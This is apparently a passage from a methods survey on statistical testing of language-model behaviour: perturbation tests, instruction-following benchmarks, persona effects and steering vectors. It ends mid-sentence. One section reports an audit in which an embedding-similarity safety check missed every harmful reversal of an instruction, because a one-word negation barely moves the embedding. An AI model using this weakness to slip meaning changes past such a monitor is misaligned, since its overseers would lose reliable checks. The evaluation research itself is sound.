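Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals are too narrow for small samples because they assume the estimate follows a normal distribution. In their simulations, the nominal 95% interval for a single rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 observations. The problem is worst for rare behaviours. If none of the 30 responses contains praise, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a true rate of up to about 11% would be compatible with the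 result.

Better methods mostly agree in the example. Newcombe's interval for the difference between two rates runs from 0.05 to 0.50. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.037, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the edit had no effect. Bowyer and colleagues consider that test too cautious and recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every rate as equally plausible. In the example, this calculation gives a probability of about 99% that the second prompt has the higher rate.

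All these calculations assume independent responses. If the 30 responses consisted of three responses to each of ten poems, they would contain less information, because responses to the same poem tend to be similar. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a model that accounts for such clusters.

### Comparing responses without labels

Often the researcher doesn't know in advance which feature of the responses will change, and so can't choose one to count. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes distribution-based perturbation analysis for this case. The method uses embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts, and cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It has four steps.

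1. **Sample.** Draw $k$ responses to the original prompt and $k$ to the edited one.
2. **Measure similarity.** Embed every response. Compute the similarity of each pair of original responses, and of each original response to each response from the edited prompt.
3. **Compare the two sets of similarities.** If the edit has no effect, an original response should resemble the new responses as much as it resembles the other originals. Rauba and colleagues measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. This is the effect size.
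4. **Shuffle.** Pool all $2k$ responses, split them at random into two new groups of $k$, and recompute the divergence. Repeat this $B$ times. If $c$ of the shuffles give a divergence at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1 + c)/(1 + B)$.

For example, if 9 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the observed divergence, the p-value is 0.01. Shuffling takes very little compute because it reuses the same responses.

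The fourth step shuffles responses rather than similarity scores because each response affects many scores. With 20 responses per prompt, the 40 responses produce 190 similarities among the originals and 400 between the groups. Suppose one response to the edited prompt is very odd, producing 20 low scores between the groups. If the 590 scores were shuffled individually, those 20 would all land among the 400 in fewer than one in 2,500 shuffles, so the result would look highly significant. If the responses are shuffled instead, the odd one lands in the second group half the time, so the result does not look significant. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) described an earlier version of the method that shuffled the scores. The 2025 version corrects this.

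*Don't Change My View* (2025) looks for ideological bias with a related test, which compares the average embeddings of responses to many tasks under two system prompts. The test shuffles responses only within each task, so that differences between tasks aren't mistaken for an effect of the system prompt. Because it compares only averages, it could miss an edit that makes responses more varied without changing their average.

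### Personas, patients and other models

In their first case study, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected only the non-medical personas to change the answers. The table gives the effect sizes for four of the nine models, with an asterisk where the p-value was below 0.05.

| Persona | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
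|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32* | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* | 0.31* | 0.18 |
| Reviewer for an AI conference | 0.28* | 0.28* | 0.30* | 0.19 |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33* | 0.19 | 0.14 |

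An effect size of 0.2 means little here, because two small samples from the same prompt would also differ somewhat. Rauba and colleagues conclude that only the larger models respond sensibly to personas. Gemma fits that conclusion, since only medical personas changed its answers. But Llama-3.1-8B, which they class as small, did as well as GPT-3.5 and arguably better than GPT-4.

The results also depend on prompt length. In a separate experiment with 600-token prompts, the nurse, practitioner and supervisor personas had significant effects, but the comedian did not. At 800 tokens and above, no persona had a significant effect.

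In the second case study, Rauba and colleagues asked language models for advice on cardiovascular disease. Some edits to the prompt, such as a new patient name, shouldn't change the advice, while others, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into a different risk group, should. For each model, they measured how often the test detected a change after each kind of edit. The best model was Phi-3 when they allowed a 1% false alarm rate and Mistral-7B when they allowed 5%. Including edits that shouldn't change the output is good practice for any such test, because it shows how often the test reacts to trivial changes.

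The third comparison kept the prompt fixed and compared other models' responses with GPT-4's. Only the responses from SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly. The other models may still answer differently from GPT-4, since a test on a small sample can miss a real difference.

### What the embedding registers

The test can detect only differences that change the similarity scores, and some important differences barely do. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), changing "Withhold" to "Administer" in "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" reverses the instruction, yet the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.96. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about funding had a similarity of 0.98 to its negation but only 0.96 to a version with "very well" inserted. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025)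 attributes the problem to the way embedding models learn from the contexts in which words appear, because opposites tend to appear in similar contexts.

Frias audited a deployed safety check meant to flag rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. It flagged a rewrite when its embedding similarity to the original fell below 0.60, and it missed all 56 harmful changes, which scored between 0.83 and nearly 1. One reason is that reversing an instruction often takes a change of one word, while a faithful restatement replaces most of the words. Across nine encoder configurations and 20 original sentences, the reversal always moved the embedding less than the restatement did.

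That comparison makes embeddings look worse than they are, because the restatements shared far fewer words with the original than the reversals did. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words, the two best encoders separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. There were only ten pairs of each type, but the results suggest that the choice of encoder matters a great deal.

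Distribution-based perturbation analysis is less vulnerable than a fixed cutoff because it tests for a shift between groups of responses, so enough samples can reveal even a small one. But in long responses, ordinary variation in wording could easily hide a reversed recommendation, and a harmless change of vocabulary could produce a clear shift. If the feature of interest can be phrased as a yes-or-no question, it is usually better to classify each response and compare the counts.

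The significance of a result can also depend on the encoder. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the persona experiment, apparently for GPT-3.5, with three other encoders, all eight personas became significant, including the four medical ones. The effect sizes were more informative. With one encoder, they were 0.03 to 0.09 for the medical personas, 0.36 for the comedian and 0.48 for the child. The robot's effect size, 0.04, was within the medical range. Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with energy distance also made all eight significant. A claim that an edit had no effect therefore needs to specify both the encoder and the distance.

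### When a harmless rewording is significant

Even with a perfect embedding, a comparison can pick up differences the user doesn't care about, because almost any edit to a prompt changes the distribution of responses a little. *Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya, Priebe and Helm, 2025) compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers when asked whether the statistician "RA Fisher" or "R.A. Fisher" was great. With 168,700 responses to each prompt, the model said yes 87.0% of the time without the dots and 94.8% with them. One description of the experiment also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not be the only cause. With 30 responses per prompt, the standard error would be about 0.07 and the difference would usually go unnoticed. With 1,000, the difference would be about six standard errors. More sampling can't fix this problem, because the difference is real.

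Their remedy is to change the null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject. The ordinary null hypothesis is that the new prompt has the same rate of "yes" as the original. Theirs is that its rate falls within the range produced by a whole set of prompts that the user considers equivalent. Statisticians call this a composite null. The test samples $m$ prompts from the set, draws $r$ responses to each and to the new prompt, and computes

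$$T = \min_{j} \, |\hat{p}_j - \hat{p}'|$$

where $\hat{p}_j$ is the observed rate for equivalent prompt $j$ and $\hat{p}'$ is the rate for the new one. If even the nearest equivalent prompt is more than a threshold $\epsilon$ away, the test reports a difference.

There must be enough prompts to cover the range. Suppose the rates of equivalent prompts are spread evenly from 0.85 to 0.95, and $\epsilon$ is 0.02. A harmless new prompt whose rate is at the edge of the range has a 20% chance of being within 0.02 of any one sampled prompt's rate. With 11 prompts, the chance that none is that close is $0.8^{11}$, or about 9%, which keeps false alarms below 10%. Each rate is only an estimate, though, so adding prompts makes it more likely that one lands near the new rate by chance and hides a real effect. In the theory, the number of responses per prompt therefore has to grow faster than the square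 of the number of prompts. In practice, the researchers estimate the range with a small pilot (20 prompts, 50 responses each), then choose $m$, $r$ and $\epsilon$ to fit the remaining budget.

The equivalent prompts varied Fisher's title and the form of his name, and replaced "was a" with "worked as a" and "statistician" with "biostatistician". With this set, the test flagged "R.A. Fisher" far less often. It easily detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", and detected a change to "geneticist" when the budget was large enough.

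The test can require a very large number of responses. One run used 26 equivalent prompts with 192,307 responses each and a threshold of 0.085. The theoretical guarantee of at most 10% false alarms began at about two million responses. Generating all the data took roughly 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $200. Sampling on this scale is affordable for one-word answers from a small model but not for essays from a large one. The guarantee is conservative, so smaller samples may often be enough. However, it also assumes that the rates are evenly spread, and the measured rates weren't. The result also depends on which prompts are treated as equivalent. Someone who thinks that biostatisticians differ from statisticians would choose a narrower set and get a stricter test.

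The remedy so far covers only yes-or-no answers. When Acharyya and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to describe why Fisher was a great statistician, a standard test on the embeddings still found a difference between "RA" and "R.A." too often, even though the prompts differed only in the dots.

### A paraphrase as a placebo

A control that takes less effort is to compare each edit with a harmless edit of the same size. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% on its own is not good evidence of gender bias.

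Larger paraphrases can change more of a model's answers. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that altered 60% flipped 14%. They therefore compare each edit with paraphrases that alter the same share of tokens. With this control, they retested an earlier finding that gender and writing style affect medical advice from two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for added expressive language on the smaller model.

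Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than resampling the same prompt would produce, but 12 of those 14 didn't stand out from the paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, so the paraphrases may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make them too strict a control.

Yang and colleagues' most sensitive measures need the probabilities of single-token answers. For essays, one could instead sample a third group of responses to a matched paraphrase of the prompt and check whether the edit produces a larger divergence than the paraphrase does.

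### Size, direction and the number of tests

A significant result shows that there is probably some difference, but the difference may be tiny or unrelated to the feature under study. For example, the dots in Fisher's name changed the rate by eight points, which was highly significant but is not evidence of the model's opinion of him.

The direction of an effect can help connect it to the feature. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, which was statistically significant but looks negligible. But changing a man to a woman lowered the logit difference between "professor" and "nurse" by about 0.5 on average. This shift rarely changed the answer because typical logit differences were so large, but it was in the direction one would expect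 from a gender stereotype.

Tests that ignore the direction of a change can miss such effects. In decisions about invented people, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Yang and colleagues found no significantly larger change than paraphrasing produced, but they tested only the size of the change. A test of its direction might have given a different result.

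Showing that an edit has no meaningful effect requires a separate test. *GENIE* (2026), which proposes a measure of novelty, tests whether its scores stay about the same after paraphrasing. The null hypothesis is that paraphrasing shifts the average score by at least a fifth of the scores' standard deviation, and the test must rule out both an increase and a decrease of that size. Showing that an edit changes a 40% rate by less than five percentage points would take over 500 responses per prompt, even if the observed rates were identical.

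Testing many edits produces false positives, just as searching through many edits does. With 20 edits that have no effect and a threshold of 0.05, at least one will look significant 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. The poem example's p-value of 0.037 would miss the corrected threshold if the researcher had tested even one other edit. In Rauba and colleagues' full persona experiment, 18 of 72 tests had p-values below 0.05, compared with about four expected by chance. The corrected threshold would be 0.0007, and at most two of the results, both for the comedian, could pass it. A shuffling test would need at least 1,439 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

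More responses can make up for the stricter threshold. To detect a rise from 40% to 70% four times out of five, a researcher needs about 40 responses per prompt when testing one edit and about 75 when testing 20. If the researcher then reports only the edit with the largest measured effect, that effect will probably be an overestimate, because picking the largest favors effects inflated by chance. Drawing new responses for that edit and for the original prompt gives a fairer estimate.

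## How do paired prompts test instruction following?

Comparing two sets of responses is much easier when a program can classify every response correctly. No program can reliably classify critiques as polite or impolite, but a simple one can check whether a critique contains a comma. A researcher can add "Do not use commas" to a prompt and count how many responses contain none. Many benchmarks now work this way, although most run only the prompt with the instruction.

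### Constraints that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a short program can check. The 25 types of instruction include writing a set number of words or bullet points, using or avoiding certain keywords, answering in JSON (a structured data format) or all capital letters, and ending with a fixed phrase. Each of the 541 prompts contains at least one such instruction.

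The main measure is strict accuracy, the share of prompts for which the response follows every constraint. GPT-4 scored 76.9% in November 2023. Counting each constraint separately raised the score to 83.6%, because a response that follows two of three constraints then earns partial credit.

The strict check can reject a response on a technicality. If the prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a loose accuracy, which accepts a response if any of eight versions of it passes, including versions without the asterisks, the first line or the last line. The loose check can wrongly accept a response that is too long, because removing the first line may bring it under the limit.

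Scores have risen considerably since then. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) reports IFEval accuracies from 56.7% to 95.1% across 66 models. But published figures don't all use the same metric. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages strict and loose accuracy, each measured over prompts and over single constraints. That average would have given GPT-4 81.3% in 2023 instead of 76.9%. In November 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Reference listed Liquid AI's own figure of 96.7% for its small model LFM3-1.7B. Liquid AI's notes for an earlier model, on the download site Ollama, describe its IFEval score as an average of strict and loose accuracies, so the 96.7% may also be an average.

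With so many models scoring near the top, researchers have moved to harder constraints. IFBench has 58 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). One forbids consecutive words from starting with the same letter. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, listed Grok 4.20 as the best model, with a score of 82.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, although one of them ranked near the top of a broad capability index. The ability to follow odd constraints exactly seems partly separate from general ability.

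### What would the model have done unasked?

One of IFEval's example prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, location and year, and adds "Use less than 487 words." The example response has about ten words, so it follows the instruction, but it would almost certainly have been that short without the instruction.

To find out whether an instruction has an effect, one has to run the prompt without it too. Suppose 20% of responses contain no comma when nobody has mentioned commas, and 90% contain none when the prompt forbids them. The effect of the instruction is

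$$P(\text{no comma} \mid \text{asked}) - P(\text{no comma} \mid \text{not asked}) = 0.90 - 0.20 = 0.70$$

or 70 percentage points. For the 487-word limit, the two rates might be 100% and 99%. Compliance is then higher than for commas, but the effect is only one point.

IFEval runs only the prompt that contains the instruction and measures whether the output complies. That is enough for a user who only wants a text without commas. But compliance doesn't show what the instruction does inside the model, or which of two models responds more to instructions, because models differ in what they write without the instruction.

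The 70 points are a net change. Between 70% and 80% of responses lack commas because of the instruction, meaning they would otherwise have had at least one. The figure is 70% if every response that would have lacked commas anyway still does, and 80% if the instruction somehow added commas to half of those responses. Separate samples can't narrow this range because they can't settle claims about individual responses.

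An instruction can also work through a side effect. A model might avoid commas by giving a three-word answer, or any formatting rule might make it write more tersely. Replacing "no commas" with "no semicolons" would test the second possibility, because the new rule is just as long and detailed but shouldn't affect commas. The prompt without the instruction is also a useful baseline in experiments that steer a model to follow an instruction it wasn't given.

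### Ten versions of one request

A model can follow an instruction in one wording but not in another. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with IFEval++, which adds nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. A language model wrote the nine variants, three of each of three kinds. One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

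- **Rewording** keeps the request and the limit but phrases them differently, for instance as a "blog-style article".
- **A distractor** adds a compatible constraint, such as separating paragraphs with a single blank line. The program still checks only the original constraint.
- **Reconfiguration** changes the constraint's values, here to "around 450 words". If a constraint has no value to change, as with JSON, the task changes instead.

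The score, reliable@*k*, is 1 if the model passes all *k* versions of a request and 0 if it fails any of them:

$$\text{reliable@}k = \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{passed}(y_j) = k\Big]$$

The benchmark averages this over the 541 requests. In the table, each of the three middle columns combines the original prompt with the three variants of one kind. For comparison, the last column shows the original accuracy raised to the tenth power, which is how often a model would pass all ten prompts if they were equally difficult and its failures were independent.

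| Model | Original only | With rewordings | With distractors | With reconfigurations | All ten | All ten, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

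Dong and colleagues emphasise the drop in scores, which is 18.3% of the original score for GPT-5 and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B. But much of the drop comes from the scoring rule. If a model failed at random, regardless of wording, its score would drop further than any of these models' scores did. The real scores are higher because failures cluster on the same difficult requests. Comparing these scores with scores from ten sampled responses to the *same* prompt would isolate the effect of the variants.

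Comparisons within the table are safer because the middle columns all require four passes. Rewording lowers scores the least for all four models, so they have less trouble understanding an unfamiliar phrasing than carrying out a slightly different task. Models also rank differently on consistency than on accuracy. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th on all ten versions.

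Many of the failures look like near misses. When the researchers sampled three responses per prompt and counted a prompt as passed if any response succeeded, Qwen3-4B scored higher than the 71.0% that Llama-3.3-70B achieved with one response per prompt. Extra attempts raise any pass rate, but they would help less if the model had misunderstood the requests.

### When an edit changes the difficulty

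A 700-word response satisfies "at least 400" but not "around 450". If a model passes the first version and fails the second, the reason may be that the second is harder, not that the model is inconsistent. Dong and colleagues suspect that distractors and reconfigurations both make a response harder to plan, even though the extra constraints are compatible with the old ones.

In their pilot experiment, they took 48 prompts with word limits and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, for 10,944 prompts in all. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many requests that it had passed. Any text of up to 600 words also satisfies the looser limit, so the new constraint can't be harder to satisfy, and the model must have written a longer text. Edits that only loosen a constraint test consistency well because they rule out difficulty as the explanation for a failure.

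Variants can also be impossible to satisfy. The researchers had GPT-5-mini look for flawed prompts and gave it the code that would check the responses. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts that they had deliberately spoiled. It also flagged some of IFEval's original prompts, many of which were flawed or ambiguous, and the researchers corrected those. Even rare errors matter, because one bad prompt makes the whole group of ten fail. If 1% of the new prompts were impossible to satisfy, about 9% of the groups would be too.

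### Deleting one constraint at a time

A pass or fail applies to the whole response, so it doesn't show which words a constraint affected or which of seven constraints led to a particular phrase. In *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) get this information by deleting constraints from the prompt while keeping the response fixed.

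Let $q$ be the request, $C$ the full set of constraints and $y_t$ the response's token at position $t$. A model scores the response once with every constraint in the prompt, and again with constraint $c_i$ deleted. The difference at each token is

$$\delta_i(t) = \log P(y_t \mid q, C, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid q, C \setminus \{c_i\}, y_{<t})$$

A positive value means the constraint made the token more likely, and a negative value means less likely. The sum of the values over all tokens is the change in the sequence log-probability. With seven constraints, the method needs eight forward passes and no new text.

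Suppose one prompt has the constraints "Answer in German" and "Begin with a greeting", and the response opens with "Hallo". Another has the constraints "Reply in JSON" and "Begin with a curly bracket", and the response opens with that bracket. The table gives invented probabilities for each opening token.

| Constraints in the prompt | Probability of "Hallo" | Probability of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
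| Both | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| First only (German, or JSON) | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Second only (greeting, or bracket) | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Deleting the greeting constraint lowers the probability of "Hallo" from 0.60 to 0.02, so its score is $\log(0.60/0.02) = 3.4$. Deleting the German constraint lowers the probability to 0.001, so its score is $\log(0.60/0.001) = 6.4$. Both constraints matter. But if we add the greeting constraint to a prompt with no other constraints, the probability stays at 0.001 and the score is zero, because the model greets the user in English. Zheng and colleagues delete constraints from the full set because a constraint's effect on a response depends on the other constraints, which testing it alone can't show.

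The bracket shows the opposite weakness. Either constraint is enough to produce it, so deleting only one changes nothing and both constraints score zero, even though deleting both would lower the bracket's probability from 0.90 to 0.01. The same happens with attention heads when either of two is sufficient. One extra pass with no constraints would reveal the problem.

Interactions like these are common. Zheng and colleagues scored 15,450 responses to prompts with five to ten constraints. At each token, they compared the sum of the leave-one-out scores with the effect of deleting all the constraints together. The two would be equal if the constraints acted independently, but they had opposite signs at 31.9% of tokens.

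### A training signal used as a measurement

Zheng and colleagues built the method to train models. A student model writes a response, and a frozen teacher model scores each token, rewarding the student for tokens to which the teacher assigns a high probability. The researchers sum the leave-one-out scores over the constraints, cap the total so that no single token dominates, and add it to that reward.

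They trained two students and tested them on seven benchmarks. A Qwen2.5 student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 51.4%, compared with 47.6% for the same training without the extra scores and 48.9% for the best competing method. On MulDimIF, a benchmark of prompts with several constraints, it scored 72.9%, compared with 70.1% for its 7-billion-parameter teacher. Scoring each constraint alone lowered the student's average to 48.7% and its accuracy on the hardest MulDimIF prompts from 59.4% to 45.3%, which supports the choice to delete from the full set.

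The second student, Qwen3-4B, averaged 64.3% against 62.8% for the best alternative. However, the researchers had used three of the seven benchmarks to choose the method's settings. On the other four, this student averaged 62.6% and the alternative 62.5%, so nearly all of its lead came from those three benchmarks. The smaller student kept a lead of about two points on the other four.

Scores for separate constraints are more useful than their sum for understanding a response. In one example, a constraint required the phrase "Hardware Components", and deleting the constraint lowered the log-probability of "Hardware" by 11.25, a factor of about 77,000. In another, the prompt asked for a postscript starting with "P.S.", but the student wrote "Postscript". The constraint lowered the log-probability of "Post" by 6.65 and raised that of "script" by 8.96, presumably because the teacher favored "P.S."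 but, given "Post", could predict the rest. The scores can also reflect an omission. One response lacked a required table, and the table constraint's largest effect was to make the word "These" much less likely, perhaps at the point where the teacher predicted the table would begin. The researchers picked these examples for their clarity, so the scores for typical responses are probably harder to interpret.

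A high score doesn't mean that the response obeys the constraint. If the prompt says "Write exactly three bullet points", a response with four can still score high, because the instruction makes the first bullet more likely and the fourth may have little effect on the score among hundreds of other tokens. The effect of a prohibition is hard to locate, because a ban on commas affects only the places where a comma might have gone. As with verse, the opening of a response can reveal a constraint such as capital letters, so later tokens will show little effect.

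Two further changes would help the method measure instruction following better. The model that wrote the response should also score it, because the teacher's probabilities only show how the teacher behaves. The researcher should also sample new responses without the constraint to see what the model writes instead.

### Adding a persona and keeping the constraints

Paired prompts can also hold the constraints fixed and change something else. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied instructions such as "act as a cardiologist", which users often add in the hope of a more expert answer. They collected real conversations in which a user had assigned a role, and wrote a version of each request without the role. They added the same one to three IFEval constraints to both versions. A simulated user continued each conversation for up to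 five turns.

IFEval's program checked the constraints. A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, used a checklist for each task to rate how deep the response's expertise was and whether it was complete enough to use. The table covers five of the eight models. Its last two columns show the change on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Strict accuracy, no persona | Strict accuracy, persona | Change in depth | Change in completeness |
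|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 |

Personas lowered strict accuracy by 17 to 30 points in every model. Most models' responses became deeper and more complete, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's did not. Accuracy fell most for required keywords, forbidden words, length limits and closing phrases, and less for titles and section labels. For example, one user asked for a search pattern for German salary data and banned commas. Without a persona, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an explanation saying that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed, but the explanation itself contained four.

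In that case, the instruction may have had little to do with the first response's success, because a bare search pattern would probably have had no commas anyway. Suppose that without a persona, 20% of responses have no commas when the prompt doesn't ask for this, and 90% when it does. With a persona, which encourages longer explanations, the rates are 5% and 75%. Compliance falls by 15 points, but the instruction still raises the rate by 70 points in both cases. The persona has changed what the model writes by default, but not how much the instruction affects it. Ji and colleagues always include the constraints, so they can't distinguish this from a persona that makes the model ignore instructions. They found that adjusting for response length hardly changed the loss, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the persona lowers compliance only by making responses longer. Running both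 prompts without the constraints would test whether the persona changes the model's default writing in other ways that matter.

The eight models' accuracies also converge, from 75–89% without a persona to 52–60% with one. Models that differ so much would not normally end up so close together, so something about the persona prompts themselves may be contributing. A sample of the failures would be worth checking by hand.

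The gains depend partly on length and on the judge. Among pairs of Qwen responses with similar lengths, the gain in depth was 0.46 instead of 0.97, and the gain in completeness was 0.23 instead of 0.69. When four models judged the same 200 pairs, the gain in completeness was about half a point with each judge, but the gain in depth ranged from 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. Personas therefore seem to make answers more complete, but the evidence for greater expertise is weaker.

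### Conflicting and uncheckable instructions

Both IFEval and the persona study remove constraints that contradict each other. Zhou and colleagues give the example of one instruction to write five paragraphs and another to use fewer than 20 words. Ji and colleagues never combine JSON with a title or a fixed closing phrase. Without this filtering, a model could fail because no response would satisfy the prompt. But real users contradict themselves, and filtered benchmarks can't show which instruction a model then follows. Researchers could test this with paired prompts, giving the model each instruction alone and then both together in each order, to see which instruction stops having an effect.

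Programs cannot check every instruction. Zhou and colleagues left out requests like "write with a funny tone" because it is unclear what would count as following them. But such requests are a large part of ordinary use, and over a third of the prompts in Zheng and colleagues' training data had constraints that only a judge model could assess. FollowBench, which covers content, situation, style, format and imitation of examples, also relies on judge models. This reliance makes scores hard to compare over time. OpenAI has retired the judges that FollowBench originally specified, so Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini, while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* used GPT-4o mini.

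Comparing responses with and without the instruction also helps here, because some of the judge's errors cancel. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of funny responses but also calls 30% of unfunny ones funny. If asking for humour raises the true share of funny responses from 10% to 90%, the judge will report a rise from 35% to 75%. The effect is still visible, but at half its true size, because the judge's errors multiply the real difference by $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. This holds only if the judge's error rates are the same for both sets of responses. A judge that sees the request for humour may be more inclined to find jokes, so it should rate each response without knowing which prompt produced it.

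## Do steering effects on multiple-choice questions carry over to free text?

Checking whether a steering vector worked is as hard as checking whether a prompt instruction worked, because no program can reliably tell whether, for example, an essay is sycophantic. Researchers have often avoided this problem by asking the steered model a question with two answers, A and B, and comparing their probabilities. But people who steer a model usually want to change what it writes, so this comparison is useful only if it predicts how steering changes the model's free text.

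### A vector from pairs of answers

Much of this work uses a method called Contrastive Activation Addition. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start with questions such as whether the model consents to using more slang, with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. They make two copies of each question, one ending in "A" and the other in "B", and save the model's activation at the letter. The steering vector is the average difference over $N$ questions:

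$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(q_i, c_i^+) - a(q_i, c_i^-)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the activation at one layer, $q_i$ is a question, $c_i^+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and $c_i^-$ is the other letter. In this example the behaviour is corrigibility, which means willingness to be corrected and changed. To steer, they add a multiple of $v$ at every position after the user's prompt. A negative multiple should suppress the behaviour.

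The two copies differ by a single token, so they are almost ideal minimal pairs. The answer that shows the behaviour has to be "A" for some questions and "B" for others, or the vector would also contain the difference between the two letters. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 continue after the letter, it typically went on to justify that answer, which suggests that the activation at the letter already reflects the behaviour.

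A/B questions became a usual test largely because they are convenient. Anthropic had already published many of them, and scoring one takes a single forward pass and no judge, so researchers can try every layer and steering strength with little compute. Multiple choice also remains usable when a judge model is withdrawn. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, used only the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, because OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-3-based scoring that the free-text version needs. Papers disagree about which test is now standard. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes multiple choice as the predominant test, while *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) calls free text with a judge model the standard setting and uses A/B letters to check that its conclusions don't depend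 on the judge's errors.

Panickssery and colleagues tested their steering vectors on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and concluded that the effects generalise to free text. The table shows part of their results for Llama 2 7B Chat, with 50 test questions per behaviour. The A/B score is the average probability of the answer letter that matches the behaviour, and the free-text score is GPT-4's rating out of 10. Each cell gives the scores with the vector subtracted, without steering, and with the vector added.

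| Behaviour | A/B questions | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.20, 0.64, 0.91 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39, 0.81, 0.90 | 2.60, 3.28, 3.84 |
| Preferring a small reward now to a larger one later | 0.40, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 |
| Refusal | 0.42, 0.74, 0.89 | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54, 0.69, 0.62 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |

Corrigibility and hallucination increase with steering in both multiple-choice answers and free text. Steering for refusal has a large effect on multiple-choice answers but almost none on free text. Adding the sycophancy vector makes the model less likely to choose the sycophantic answer but makes its free text more sycophantic. Someone who chose vectors by their multiple-choice scores would have kept the refusal vector and discarded the sycophancy one.

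### Propensity and steerability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, defined two measures for A/B tests. Propensity is the logit of the letter that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other letter. Steerability is how quickly propensity rises with steering strength. They measure propensity $m$ at seven strengths $\lambda$, from −1.5 to 1.5, and take the slope of the best-fitting straight line. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope is

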